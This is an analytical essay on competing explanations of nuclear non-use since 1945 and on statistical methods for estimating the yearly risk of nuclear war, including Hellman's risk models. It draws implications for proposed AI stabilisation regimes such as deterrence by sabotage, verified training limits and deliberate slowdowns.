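# What surviving the nuclear age tells us about plans to stabilise advanced AI

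## Why explanations of nuclear survival matter for AI

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since then. In that time the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from one to nine. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for some four decades and for much of that time could have destroyed each other within hours, but they never fought an open war. Scholars and former officials still disagree about why.

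Their disagreement now matters for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), leading technologists warned in July 2026 that "they could be close to automating AI research", which might push the technology beyond human understanding or control. Several plans for preventing an AI catastrophe resemble the arrangements around nuclear weapons. Each plan is a stabilisation regime, meaning a set of threats, rules, institutions or technical limits meant to keep a dangerous technology from causing catastrophe.

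One argument for plans to stabilise advanced AI is that people managed the nuclear danger, so they can manage the AI danger by similar means. This assumes that deliberate controls kept nuclear weapons unused, when something else may have done so, and that whatever worked for warheads will work for software. Both assumptions need checking, because the lesson for AI depends on what prevented nuclear war. If it was fear of retaliation, a planner should ask whether a rival's threats would frighten an AI developer in the same way. If moral revulsion against the bomb was the main reason, threats are the wrong thing to copy, and if the world was mostly lucky, there is no method to copy.

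### Deterrence and mutual assured destruction

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that makes it not worth doing. People often confuse it with defence. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) distinguished the two by the message a state sends an attacker. A state that relies on defence tries to convince the attacker that the attack will fail, as France did with the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along the German border. A state that relies on deterrence may have no defence at all, but it threatens to punish the attacker so severely that the punishment would outweigh anything the attacker could gain.

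The promise to retaliate is credible only if the victim can still keep it after the attack. If a surprise strike could destroy most of a country's missiles on the ground, its threat would not be credible. Waltz argued that when each side can disarm the other with one strike, each also has a strong incentive to strike first, if only for fear that the other will. The remedy is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States get it by putting missiles in submarines, moving them around on land or burying them in hardened silos.

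When two enemies both have second-strike capability, whichever starts a nuclear war can expect to be destroyed in it. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The idea took official form in the 1960s under Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, McNamara's staff wanted the bomber, land-based missile and submarine forces each to carry warheads equivalent to 400 megatons, a megaton being the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. The fixed number was also useful domestically because it limited what the armed services could ask for. William Kaufmann, who had advised McNamara, later called the plan "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily".

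MAD can also withstand a good deal of technical change. Waltz noted that when Britain launched *Dreadnought* in 1906, its range and guns made older battleships obsolete. But missiles do not have to fight other missiles, so a better missile on one side leaves the other side's missiles as deadly as before. Waltz allowed one exception, a breakthrough in anti-missile defence.

### Four explanations of survival

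The dispute over what deserves credit for nuclear survival is also a dispute over policy. Considine (2025) observes in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* that supporters of deterrence and supporters of disarmament both take survival as their goal. They disagree about whether nuclear weapons provide or threaten it.

Waltz is the best-known advocate of deterrence as the explanation, though in 1981 he named two causes of the long absence of general war. The first was that the world had two great powers instead of several, which made it easier to see who threatened whom and to judge their strength. The second was the bomb, which made the consequences of a mistake much worse. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s with vague plans and hopes of an easy win, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev were exceedingly careful when they faced each other over Soviet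 missiles in Cuba in 1962. A state close to winning a large war against a nuclear power is also close to provoking its own destruction, so it can safely seek only small gains, which are seldom worth a war. In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his view that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero", and contrasts it with that of the political scientist Scott Sagan, who expects deterrence to break down eventually in South Asia.

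John Lewis Gaddis, the historian who named these decades the "long peace", also thinks that nuclear weapons contributed to it, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (2015). The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the weapons little or no credit and instead credits the growth of empathy and self-control.

Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, judged the deterrence account "either wrong or incomplete" and argued that a norm helps explain why nuclear weapons have not been used. The norm is a shared conviction that using them is illegitimate, even where it might bring a military advantage. Deterrence explains non-use least well where the other side could not retaliate in kind. The United States fought for years in Vietnam against an enemy without nuclear weapons and withdrew without using its own. A defender of deterrence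 can reply that North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese backing, so the case is not decisive. But the two accounts partly explain different things, since deterrence is mainly a theory of why the great powers did not fight one another, while the taboo is a theory of why the weapons stayed unused in the wars that did happen.

Others credit institutions such as treaties that cap arsenals, inspections that check the caps, and direct lines between leaders. Six former Kennedy officials, including McNamara, wrote in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the end of the crisis showed "the value of serious and sustained communication". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the year after the crisis. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, McNamara recalled its first use, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when one Soviet message read, "If you want war, you'll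 get war." A hotline can carry threats as well as reassurance, but a prompt threat from the right person may still prevent a misunderstanding. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for agreed limits, says a more dangerous era lies ahead without new ones.

The usual doubt about institutions is that they may be a result of peace rather than its cause. In a 2025 article summarised by India's World, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the post-war Western institutions resulted from political settlements between the great powers, and that scholars have mistaken them for the source of the peace. His examples include NATO and the Bretton Woods monetary arrangements, so his argument does not cover hotlines or warhead inspections. The same doubt still applies to those measures, because states may sign treaties after they have already decided not to fight.

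Another explanation is luck, meaning survival that the intended controls did not produce and that could easily have gone otherwise. When the interviewer asked who deserved the credit for surviving the Cuban crisis, McNamara began with "Luck. Luck was a factor", and then praised the handling of the crisis and the wisdom of both leaders. In Errol Morris's *The Fog of War*, a documentary built around McNamara's recollections, he went further, saying that "we lucked out" and that rational men had come very close to destroying their own societies. His emphasis seems to have shifted over the years. The Time essay, written for an anniversary of the crisis, had called its resolution "fundamentally the achievement of two men". In January 1992 McNamara learned in Havana that 162 nuclear warheads had been on the island in 1962, when the CIA believed there were none, so those managing the crisis had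 lacked a fact that partly determined how much credit their management deserved.

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck" (quoted in Nautilus). Acheson had urged an air strike on the missile sites, so he had some reason to withhold credit from Kennedy, who rejected it. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), Benoît Pelopidas complains that political and military leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck in avoiding nuclear disaster, while scholars have left it out of their accounts. In an earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he links the belief that leaders can control nuclear crises to overconfidence.

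### Safety that nobody designed

We may have survived the nuclear age because people built controls that worked, because we were lucky, or because the situation was robust though nobody designed it to be. In the third case, survival owes little to anyone's controls, but it isn't luck either, because things could not easily have gone otherwise.

Fear is the most likely example of a safeguard that nobody designed. Leaders may avoid nuclear war because the weapons terrify them, whatever doctrine their staffs have written. "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" Waltz asked, and Kennedy and Khrushchev did not need a planner to raise that question. Gaddis made a related point about the whole post-war system, in a passage that appears in History News Network's *The Myth of the Liberal Order*, an extract from *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that the nations of the era "lucked into"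 an arrangement that served order better than anyone might have expected, "without anyone's having designed it". On this view, states arrived at the system partly by luck, and the realities of power then sustained it. The political scientist John Mueller (2020) credits a general aversion to war and treats international institutions as its result. Nobody designed that aversion either, and it would protect people even in a world without the bomb.

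If nuclear safety was not designed, it would support optimism about the nuclear situation, and perhaps about situations that closely resemble it, but not about anyone's ability to engineer a regime for a different technology. Similarly, villagers whose homes have never flooded because a natural ridge stands between them and the river have good reason to stay where they are, but no reason to think that they could build a dam.

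It is disputed whether deterrence was undesigned. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued against the idea of an automatic balance in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, writing that deterrence in the 1960s would be "the product of sustained intelligent effort". A force that could survive a first strike was hard to build and keep. The superpowers also chose some of their restraints. The *Foreign Affairs* extract lists three: they did not use their nuclear weapons, their troops did not openly kill one another, and each kept its forces out of the sphere of influence it recognised as the other's.

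So two people can agree that deterrence worked and still draw different lessons for AI. If Wohlstetter was right, strategists have had at least one large success in designing a regime, and their work is worth studying step by step. If fear alone deterred leaders, planners have to ask whether advanced AI frightens them in the same way. There is reason to doubt it, because Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon does, while a government that leads in AI may mainly see what it stands to gain.

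### A regime that is still running

The past tense in "nuclear danger was managed" is also misleading, because the danger has not ended. An exit is a lasting end to a period of acute danger, after which the yearly risk stays very low. Dismantling every warhead and reliably preventing anyone from rebuilding them would be an exit. A holding regime contains a danger without ending it, so risk keeps adding up while the regime lasts. The nuclear order is a holding regime, since thousands of warheads remain and governments still threaten to use them. A good record so far does not remove the future risk.

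Parts of that regime have recently lapsed or weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up. Most states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but its review conference ended without consensus in May 2026, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. A month earlier, Jan Hoekema (2026) wrote in *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo* that the treaty was "in a survival mode" and that people increasingly felt nuclear weapons were normal weapons.

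Governments are meanwhile spending on deterrence. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal, and the United States has been pursuing a large missile-defence programme, the "Golden Dome", since January 2025. Waltz considered MAD stable unless missile defences became effective, which the Golden Dome would be if it worked well enough. His argument also relied on there being two great powers, but Perry World House now counts three nuclear "peers" and doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to them.

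None of this has led to nuclear war. But a few months without a treaty or a war are very weak evidence that the treaty was unnecessary, just as its years in force did not prove that it was keeping the peace. Arsenals, treaties and the number of nuclear-armed states have all changed since 1945, so the years since then do not test a single regime. Anyone who draws on this record has to say which arrangement they are drawing on.

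### The AI proposals to be judged

Four kinds of proposal are at issue.

- **Deterrence by sabotage.** Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), whose name echoes MAD, states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.
- **Verified limits on training.** States would agree to restrict the computing runs that produce the most powerful AI systems, and would rely on verification, meaning checks on whether each party keeps to the agreement.
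- **Incident channels.** Governments and developers would keep open lines for reporting AI accidents and explaining ambiguous events before a rival misreads them.
- **Deliberate slowdowns.** Developers or governments would hold back the most dangerous work for a time, so that safety research and oversight could catch up.

MAIM is more plausible if deterrence explains why we survived the nuclear age, while verified limits and incident channels are more plausible if norms and institutions explain it. The case for a slowdown depends least on believing that anyone managed the nuclear danger well. A slowdown might serve as a stopgap for a few years while people look for a way out of the danger, and the risk depends heavily on how many years it must last.

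## What decades without nuclear war show about the yearly risk

A regime that has to last for decades needs a very low yearly failure rate, which is the chance that it fails in a given year if it hasn't failed before. For example, a regime with a 1% yearly failure rate has about a 37% chance of lasting a century, while one with a 0.1% rate has about a 90% chance. For nuclear weapons, the most obvious evidence about this rate is the decades without a nuclear war.

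Doctors often face evidence of this kind, such as a surgeon's perfect record over a few dozen operations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls this a zero-numerator problem because the observed frequency of failure is a fraction with zero on top. The true rate is presumably above zero, but there are no failures from which to estimate it.

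### An upper limit on the rate

The limit depends partly on when the count starts. Counting from just after Hiroshima and Nagasaki gives 81 years without nuclear war by 2026. But only the United States had the bomb for the first four of those years, so no two countries could have fought a nuclear war with each other. Counting from the first Soviet test, in August 1949, gives 77 years, which is the better figure for a regime of mutual threats.

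Suppose the yearly rate, p, was the same throughout. The chance of 77 clean years in a row is then (1 − p)^77, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^77 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 3.8%.

If the true yearly risk were higher than 3.8%, the chance of going this long without nuclear war would have been less than one in twenty. The probability that the risk is below 3.8% also depends on how plausible each level of risk was before considering this record, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

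Starting in 1945 lowers the bound to 3.6%. Starting after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 raises it to 4.6%, and counting only the 35 years since the Soviet collapse in 1991 raises it to 8.2%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons a shortcut that works for all of these periods. When no events occur in n trials and n is above 30, the upper limit is about 3/n.

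Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor at Stanford, applied similar arithmetic to the 64 years without war among nuclear states that Waltz had called striking. In the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *How confident should a nuclear optimist be*, Hellman wrote that nobody could project those 64 years more than 21 years ahead with 95% confidence, or 14 years with 99% confidence. His figures match the average wait for a war at the highest rate consistent with the record at each confidence level (64 divided by 3.0 and by 4.6). This standard is lenient, because at either rate a war within 21 years would be more likely than not. He compared Waltz's optimism to that of NASA managers before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, who took a run of successful launches as evidence that the next would be safe. By the same formula, those roughly two dozen successes were compatible with a failure rate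 of up to 12% per launch.

An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate, even for someone who wants to be cautious. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% when they used the 3/n limit as the test's false-positive rate, and at 5.3% when they used their best estimate. Using the limit seemed cautious, but it made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, a planner who treats the 3.8% limit as the actual yearly rate of nuclear failure may accept a replacement for deterrence that is more dangerous than deterrence.

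### Two standard estimates and why they differ

A best estimate has to start from a prior, which is how plausible each possible rate of nuclear war was before the evidence. We then multiply each rate's plausibility by the chance of seeing no nuclear war over the period at that rate, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is how plausible each rate is after the evidence.

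Laplace's rule assumes at the start that every yearly rate between 0 and 100% is equally plausible. After S failures in T years, the chance of a failure next year is then (S + 1)/(T + 2). With no failures in 77 years, that is 1/79, or about 1.3%. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 100%. The formula becomes (S + 0.5)/(T + 1), which gives 0.5/78, or about 0.6%.

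Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the data, while Jeffreys' prior adds half of each. If there had been ten nuclear wars in 77 years, the choice would hardly matter, since the two estimates would be 13.9% and 13.5%. Statisticians call such priors "noninformative", but with no real failures the entire numerator comes from the prior, so halving the imaginary failure roughly halves the estimate.

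Laplace's and Jeffreys' priors are also strange things to believe about nuclear war. As Winkler and colleagues point out, both put half their weight on yearly rates above 50%. Someone who held Laplace's prior in 1949 would have given the world a 1 in 78 chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war, or about a 6% chance if they held Jeffreys' prior.

Another fault of Laplace's rule is that its answer for a stretch of time depends on the length of each trial, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. If each of the 77 years is a trial, the rule gives about a 50% chance of another 77 years without nuclear war. If the whole period is one trial, it gives about 67%. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by dividing the time into ever shorter trials and taking the limit. After T years without an event, the chance of t more years without one is then T/(T + t).

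This formula gives a 1 in 78 chance of nuclear war next year, almost the same as Laplace's. The chance of avoiding one stays above 95% for only about four years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version still contains an imaginary event, so it performs badly where there is good reason to expect a long wait. Advocates of deterrence think they have such a reason, but the formula can't be used to check whether they are right.

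### Comparing safe and dangerous regimes

Comparing particular rates is often more useful. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The rates in this table are illustrative. The last column applies to someone who started with even odds between a rate of 0.1% a year and the rate in that row.

| Illustrative yearly rate | Chance of 77 quiet years | Likelihood ratio for 0.1% over this rate | Belief in 0.1% afterwards |
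|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.93 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 1 | – |
| 1% | 46% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 2% | 21% | 4.4 | 81% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 48 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.03% | about 3,100 | over 99.9% |

Decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against the highest levels of yearly risk, leaving aside whether a history that only survivors can observe is a fair test. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, made this argument about a risk of 10% a year, at which the chance of surviving 60 years is below 1 in 500.

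The record does little to distinguish between lower rates. A regime with a yearly risk of 1% is ten times as dangerous as one with 0.1%, yet the safer regime is only twice as likely to have produced 77 years without nuclear war. Even a regime that could never fail would be only 2.2 times as likely to have produced them as the 1% regime, so the record can't shift the odds against 1% by more than that factor. Someone who began 90% sure of 1% over 0.1% should still be 82% sure of it, while someone who began 90% sure of 0.1% should now be 95% sure, so the two can still reasonably disagree.

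Many published estimates fall in this unhelpful range. The physicist David Gross says the risk has risen from 1% to about 2% a year, according to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*. In a survey presented by Harvard's Belfer Center, experts gave a median probability of 5% to a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2045, which is about a quarter of a percent a year if spread evenly over two decades. Hellman earlier estimated 0.02% to 0.5% a year for full-scale war starting in one particular way. These figures describe somewhat different events. If they described the same one, 77 years without such an event would have had an 82% chance at a quarter of a percent a year, and a 46% chance at Gross's earlier 1%. The record therefore favours the surveyed experts' estimate over Gross's earlier one by less than two to one. It does not test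 his present figure of 2%, because he thinks the risk used to be lower.

The scarcity of large wars of any kind since 1945, which a supporter of deterrence could say this count leaves out, is not by itself good evidence that nuclear weapons made such wars rarer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) modelled the wars of 1823–2003 on the assumption that the underlying chance of war never changes. Most of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long, and with as few large wars, as the real one from 1940 to 2003. The model still gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. A real improvement could, however, be too small or too recent to stand out from such noisy data.

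### How much survival should change a prior

Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, worked through an example of the prior's effect in *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (2024). The example starts just after the Cuban missile crisis. It assumes that the crisis had a 25% chance of becoming a nuclear war and that an equally severe crisis has a 4% chance of happening in any year. Multiplying these gives a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war. Sixty-two years then pass without one.

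How far 62 years without nuclear war should lower a 1% estimate of the yearly risk depends on how certain someone was of that estimate beforehand. On Dynomight's broad prior, which averages 1% but allows for rates from almost nothing to several percent, the estimate falls to 0.637%. On a narrow prior, held by someone almost certain that the rate was close to 1%, it falls only to 0.986%.

We can judge these priors by how much experience would justify them. If they are beta distributions, the standard form for a prior on a probability, the broad one carries about as much weight as 110 years of observation with one war, and the narrow one about as much as 4,400 years with 44 wars. Nobody has that much experience, and Dynomight reasonably concludes that the geopolitics is too complicated for anyone to be so sure of 1%. A narrow prior around 0.01% would need just as much defending, so the same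 objection applies to people who are confident that deterrence is safe.

### How long a clean record would have to be

Dynomight adds that another 1,000 years without nuclear war "would really prove something". By the 3/n shortcut, they would show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below about 0.3%. More generally, showing that the yearly risk is below p with the same confidence takes about 3/p years without nuclear war.

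- **1% a year** takes about 300 years, so a count that began in 1949 would have to stay clean until the 2240s.
- **0.1% a year** takes about 3,000 years.
- **0.01% a year** takes about 30,000 years, several times the length of written history.

These rates are illustrative targets, but any regime meant to last for centuries would need rates about as low. A clean record would take too long to establish such rates for nuclear deterrence, and a record of only a few years certainly can't establish them for an AI regime. Confidence in rates this low has to come from other evidence.

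Doctors can often use an older treatment's record to judge the risk of a new one. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans, which 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. That record alone puts the upper limit on the rate of serious reactions at 1.8%. But radiologists knew from long use that the old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a prior built around that figure lowered the limit to 0.11%, so most of the reassurance came from the old agent's record. Nuclear deterrence had no predecessor with a measured failure rate.

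### When the rate varies

People often project a yearly risk of nuclear war forward by assuming that each year carries the same, independent risk. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026) reports that three Nobel laureates, including Gross, warned that the "half-life" of civilisation is 34 years. At a constant risk of 2% a year, the chance of having avoided nuclear war falls to one half in that time.

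*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a forecaster who says 2% a year is usually unsure of the rate and would lower it after decades without nuclear war. For example, if the 2% is an average of two equally plausible rates, 0.1% and 3.9%, the chance of 34 years without nuclear war is 61% instead of 50%, and the chance of a century without one is 46% instead of 13%. With the post's own inputs, allowing for this learning lowers the chance of nuclear war within a century from 76% to 57%.

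That correction still assumes a fixed rate that the forecaster doesn't know. But Hellman describes the past risk as "highly time-varying", with its peak in the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose, again as an illustration, that almost all the danger since 1949 came in five crises, each in a different year. The record then contains five trials instead of 77, and the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45% per crisis. If only one crisis was dangerous, the bound is 95%.

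This is why the peaceful outcome in 1962 is weak evidence of how dangerous the crisis was. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, Hellman notes, while the president's speechwriter remembered Kennedy giving odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". A peaceful outcome is only about twice as likely under Bundy's estimate as under even odds of war, the high end of Kennedy's range.

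An average yearly risk also doesn't show whether the risk is steady or concentrated in crises. Three crises with a 20% risk each leave a 51% chance of no war, and 77 years at a steady 0.9% leave a 50% chance. These illustrative histories would look the same in a record of whether war occurred, but they call for different precautions. Each year of delay adds about the same risk if the risk is steady, but if it is concentrated in crises, calm years add very little and most of the effort should go into preventing or surviving crises. Someone who defends an AI regime by pointing to several quiet years should therefore have to say how many serious confrontations it went through in that time.

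The future may also bring more or fewer crises than the past. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing every year. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk rises from about 1% to 17% a year. Even at the higher rate, there is a 48% chance that four years would pass without disaster, so surviving a few years would be only weak evidence against his estimate.

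Some changes may also have lowered the risk. The world's nuclear stockpile has shrunk by more than 80% since its Cold War peak, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), although nearly all contact between the US and Russian militaries below the highest levels has ended. James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory argues in *Reflections* that the world changes too fast for anyone to trust projections of nuclear risk beyond about a decade. He also doubts the familiar argument that any yearly risk above zero must end in catastrophe. The argument holds if the risk never declines, but if the yearly risk falls fast enough, the cumulative probability of catastrophe can stay well below 100% however many years pass.

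## Building a yearly estimate from the steps that lead to war

The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is compatible with very different yearly risks, but the same decades also provide evidence from crises and false alarms that went part of the way to war. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses partial failures like these to estimate the rate of a complete failure that nobody has seen. An analyst describes a chain of events that would end in the failure, then estimates how often the first event happens each year and the chance of each later event given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these figures gives the yearly rate of failure by that route.

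Engineers developed the method for machines. According to the National Academies, its first full-scale use was a 1975 study of reactor accidents by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman explains it with the supersonic airliner Concorde. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, when a tyre burst on runway debris, a fuel tank ruptured and the leaking fuel caught fire. But Concorde tyres had already failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst could have combined those figures with data on fires and crashes in other aircraft to estimate the risk of such a crash. This chain of events is easy to pick out in hindsight, but beforehand the analyst would have had to consider many others, including cracked wings and engine faults.

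### Hellman's model of a crisis over Cuba

In March 2008 Hellman published what appears to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He was working alone, so he modelled only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. He later explained the model in plain English in a Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| Step | Hellman's figure | Basis | Yearly probability of getting this far |
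|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a major crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years | 6% |
| It becomes a major crisis | One in three | One of the three did | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgement | 0.2–1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgement | 0.02–0.5% |

The three initiating events were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, which helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and a later American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Hellman considered whether one in three was too high for the second step, since leaders might have learned from the Cuban crisis, but he kept it because the two later events suggested that leaders hadn't learned enough.

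For the third step, Hellman relied on people who had managed the 1962 crisis. He cited Kennedy's odds (one in three to even) and Bundy's (about 1%). He also cited McNamara, who feared he would not live to see another Saturday night, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, who recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman gave Bundy and Dillon little weight because they had not known about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes near Cuba or the battlefield nuclear weapons on the island.

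### How much of the estimate is evidence

The first two steps together contain only one piece of data. Three initiating events in 50 years, multiplied by one crisis in three events, is one crisis in 50 years. If Hellman had counted ten initiating events, the first figure would have been 20% a year and the second one in ten, and the product would still have been 2% a year. A single crisis is weak evidence for a rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one crisis in 2,000 years to one in nine years.

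Hellman acknowledged that someone could argue for 1% or 4% a year instead of 2%, though he thought this would not change the conclusion much. It would widen the final range to between 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference.

No data support the estimates for the last two steps, which account for the whole published range. The high estimate for each step is five times the low one, so the top of the range is 25 times the bottom. The decision to discount Bundy's estimate matters even more. Using his 1% at the third step lowers the bottom of the range from 0.02% to 0.002% a year. Hellman had good reason to think that Bundy was missing important facts, but some of what historians learned later is reassuring. According to a history based on Soviet archives, which the handout quotes, the Kremlin considered letting its commander in Cuba fire battlefield nuclear weapons at an invasion force but then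 sent orders forbidding it.

It is also unclear which step Kennedy's odds describe. If he meant full-scale nuclear war, his figure already covers the fourth step, and the range for full-scale war should be 0.2% to 1%. Hellman kept the extra step to avoid seeming alarmist. He has since decided that an analyst should aim for accuracy rather than caution.

Multiplying average chances can also mislead when the steps share a cause. Suppose half of all major crises are mild, with a 10% chance of going nuclear and, if they do, a 10% chance of becoming full-scale war. The other half are severe, and both chances are 50%. The average chance at each step is 30%, and 30% of 30% is 9%. But the true chance that a crisis ends in full-scale war is 13%, the average of 1% for mild crises and 25% for severe ones. The 9% figure is too low because most crises that go nuclear are severe, which makes the average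 chance at the last step 43%, not 30%.

We can't tell from the long peace where in Hellman's range the true risk lies. The chance of 77 years without such a war is about 98% if the yearly risk is 0.02% and 68% if it is 0.5%, so the long peace is only 1.4 times as likely at the low end of the range as at the high end.

### From one route to 1% a year

Hellman regards his 2008 range as a lower bound because it covers only one route to nuclear war. The National Academies list seven classes of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, among them preventive attack, unauthorised launch and a third party drawing two nuclear powers into a war. Hellman puts the risk of full-scale war from all causes at about 1% a year, meaning between 0.3% and 3%.

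Hellman reached that figure of 1% a year by ruling out 10% and 0.1%, rather than by modelling the other routes and adding them up. Following a suggestion from Scouras, he now prefers to estimate the risk only to the nearest power of ten. He thinks the survival record rules out 10%. He rejects 0.1% because it would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. He counts one major crisis in the 66 years from 1955, which would mean about 15 in 1,000 years, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.

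The case against 0.1% depends on the same judgement as the older model. At the low end of the 2008 figures, a major crisis has a 1% chance of ending in full-scale war (10% of 10%). The chance that at least one of 15 crises ends that way is then 14%, compared with 99% at the high end. Someone who shares Bundy's view of 1962 therefore has no reason to accept Hellman's floor.

One crisis in 66 years is also too few to produce a risk of 1% a year by itself. Even at Kennedy's odds, such crises would contribute between 0.5% and 0.8% a year, so lesser crises, accidents and other routes would have to account for the rest. That is plausible, but Hellman has not estimated these other risks separately. He reports informally polling about 1,000 people, most of whom agreed that 10% seemed too high and 0.1% too low. Their agreement with his intuition does not show that it is correct.

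### A model of war by false alarm

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled a different route to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counter-attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of events would produce a failure.

In the American warning system, operators first investigate a signal from a single type of sensor. If a second type confirms it, they hold a more serious conference to assess the threat. If they are then highly confident that an attack is under way, they brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 alarms a year at the first stage, and none or two a year at the second. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm in any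 country that had reached a leader as a possible reason to launch. It occurred in 1995, when Russia detected a Norwegian scientific rocket. They assumed that during a crisis, a single unresolved signal could be enough for an alarm to reach a leader in this way.

Many inputs were uncertain, so each was given a range of values and the model was run 10,000 times with different draws from those ranges. The average yearly risk was 2% and the median 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. About half the average risk came from periods outside a crisis. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in those periods lowered the average to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

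Barrett and colleagues took their most likely rate of crises, 2% a year, from Hellman's work, so their results are not independent support for his 1%. They also had no case of a leader launching on a false alarm, so they used a formula equivalent to Laplace's rule. With one alarm and no launch, it gives an average launch probability of one in three, most of which comes from the imaginary failure that the rule adds. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably the weakest part of their approach, and they advise readers to give ranges and trends more weight than particular values.

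Their comparison of safeguards is more useful. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, warning times would be longer and operators could resolve more false alarms before leaders had to decide. In the model, this cut the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, or from 0.3% to 0.03% if only crises are dangerous. Keeping both countries' forces off high alert half the time cut the median risk only from 0.9% to 0.5%. But even these comparisons can reflect the model's assumptions. Reducing the number of false alarms helped less than expected, partly because, with fewer harmless alarms on record, the formula assigned a higher chance that the next one would reach a leader.

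### Published estimates side by side

In its survey, the Belfer Center asked experts directly for the overall probability. Their median answer was just below the bottom of Hellman's current range.

| Source | Event | Published figure, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University handout (Hellman's 2008 model) | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war from any cause | About 1% (0.3–3%) |
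| Barrett and colleagues, main case | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | Median 0.9%, mean 2% |
| Barrett and colleagues, crises only | The same | Median 0.3%, mean 1% |
| Belfer Center survey | Nuclear catastrophe killing at least 10 million people | About 0.25%, converted from 5% by 2045 |

The figures cover different events, so we should not expect them all to agree. But the main-case median for a launch on a false alarm is more than three times the surveyed experts' figure for a nuclear catastrophe from any cause, including false alarms, so at least one of the two is probably far from correct.

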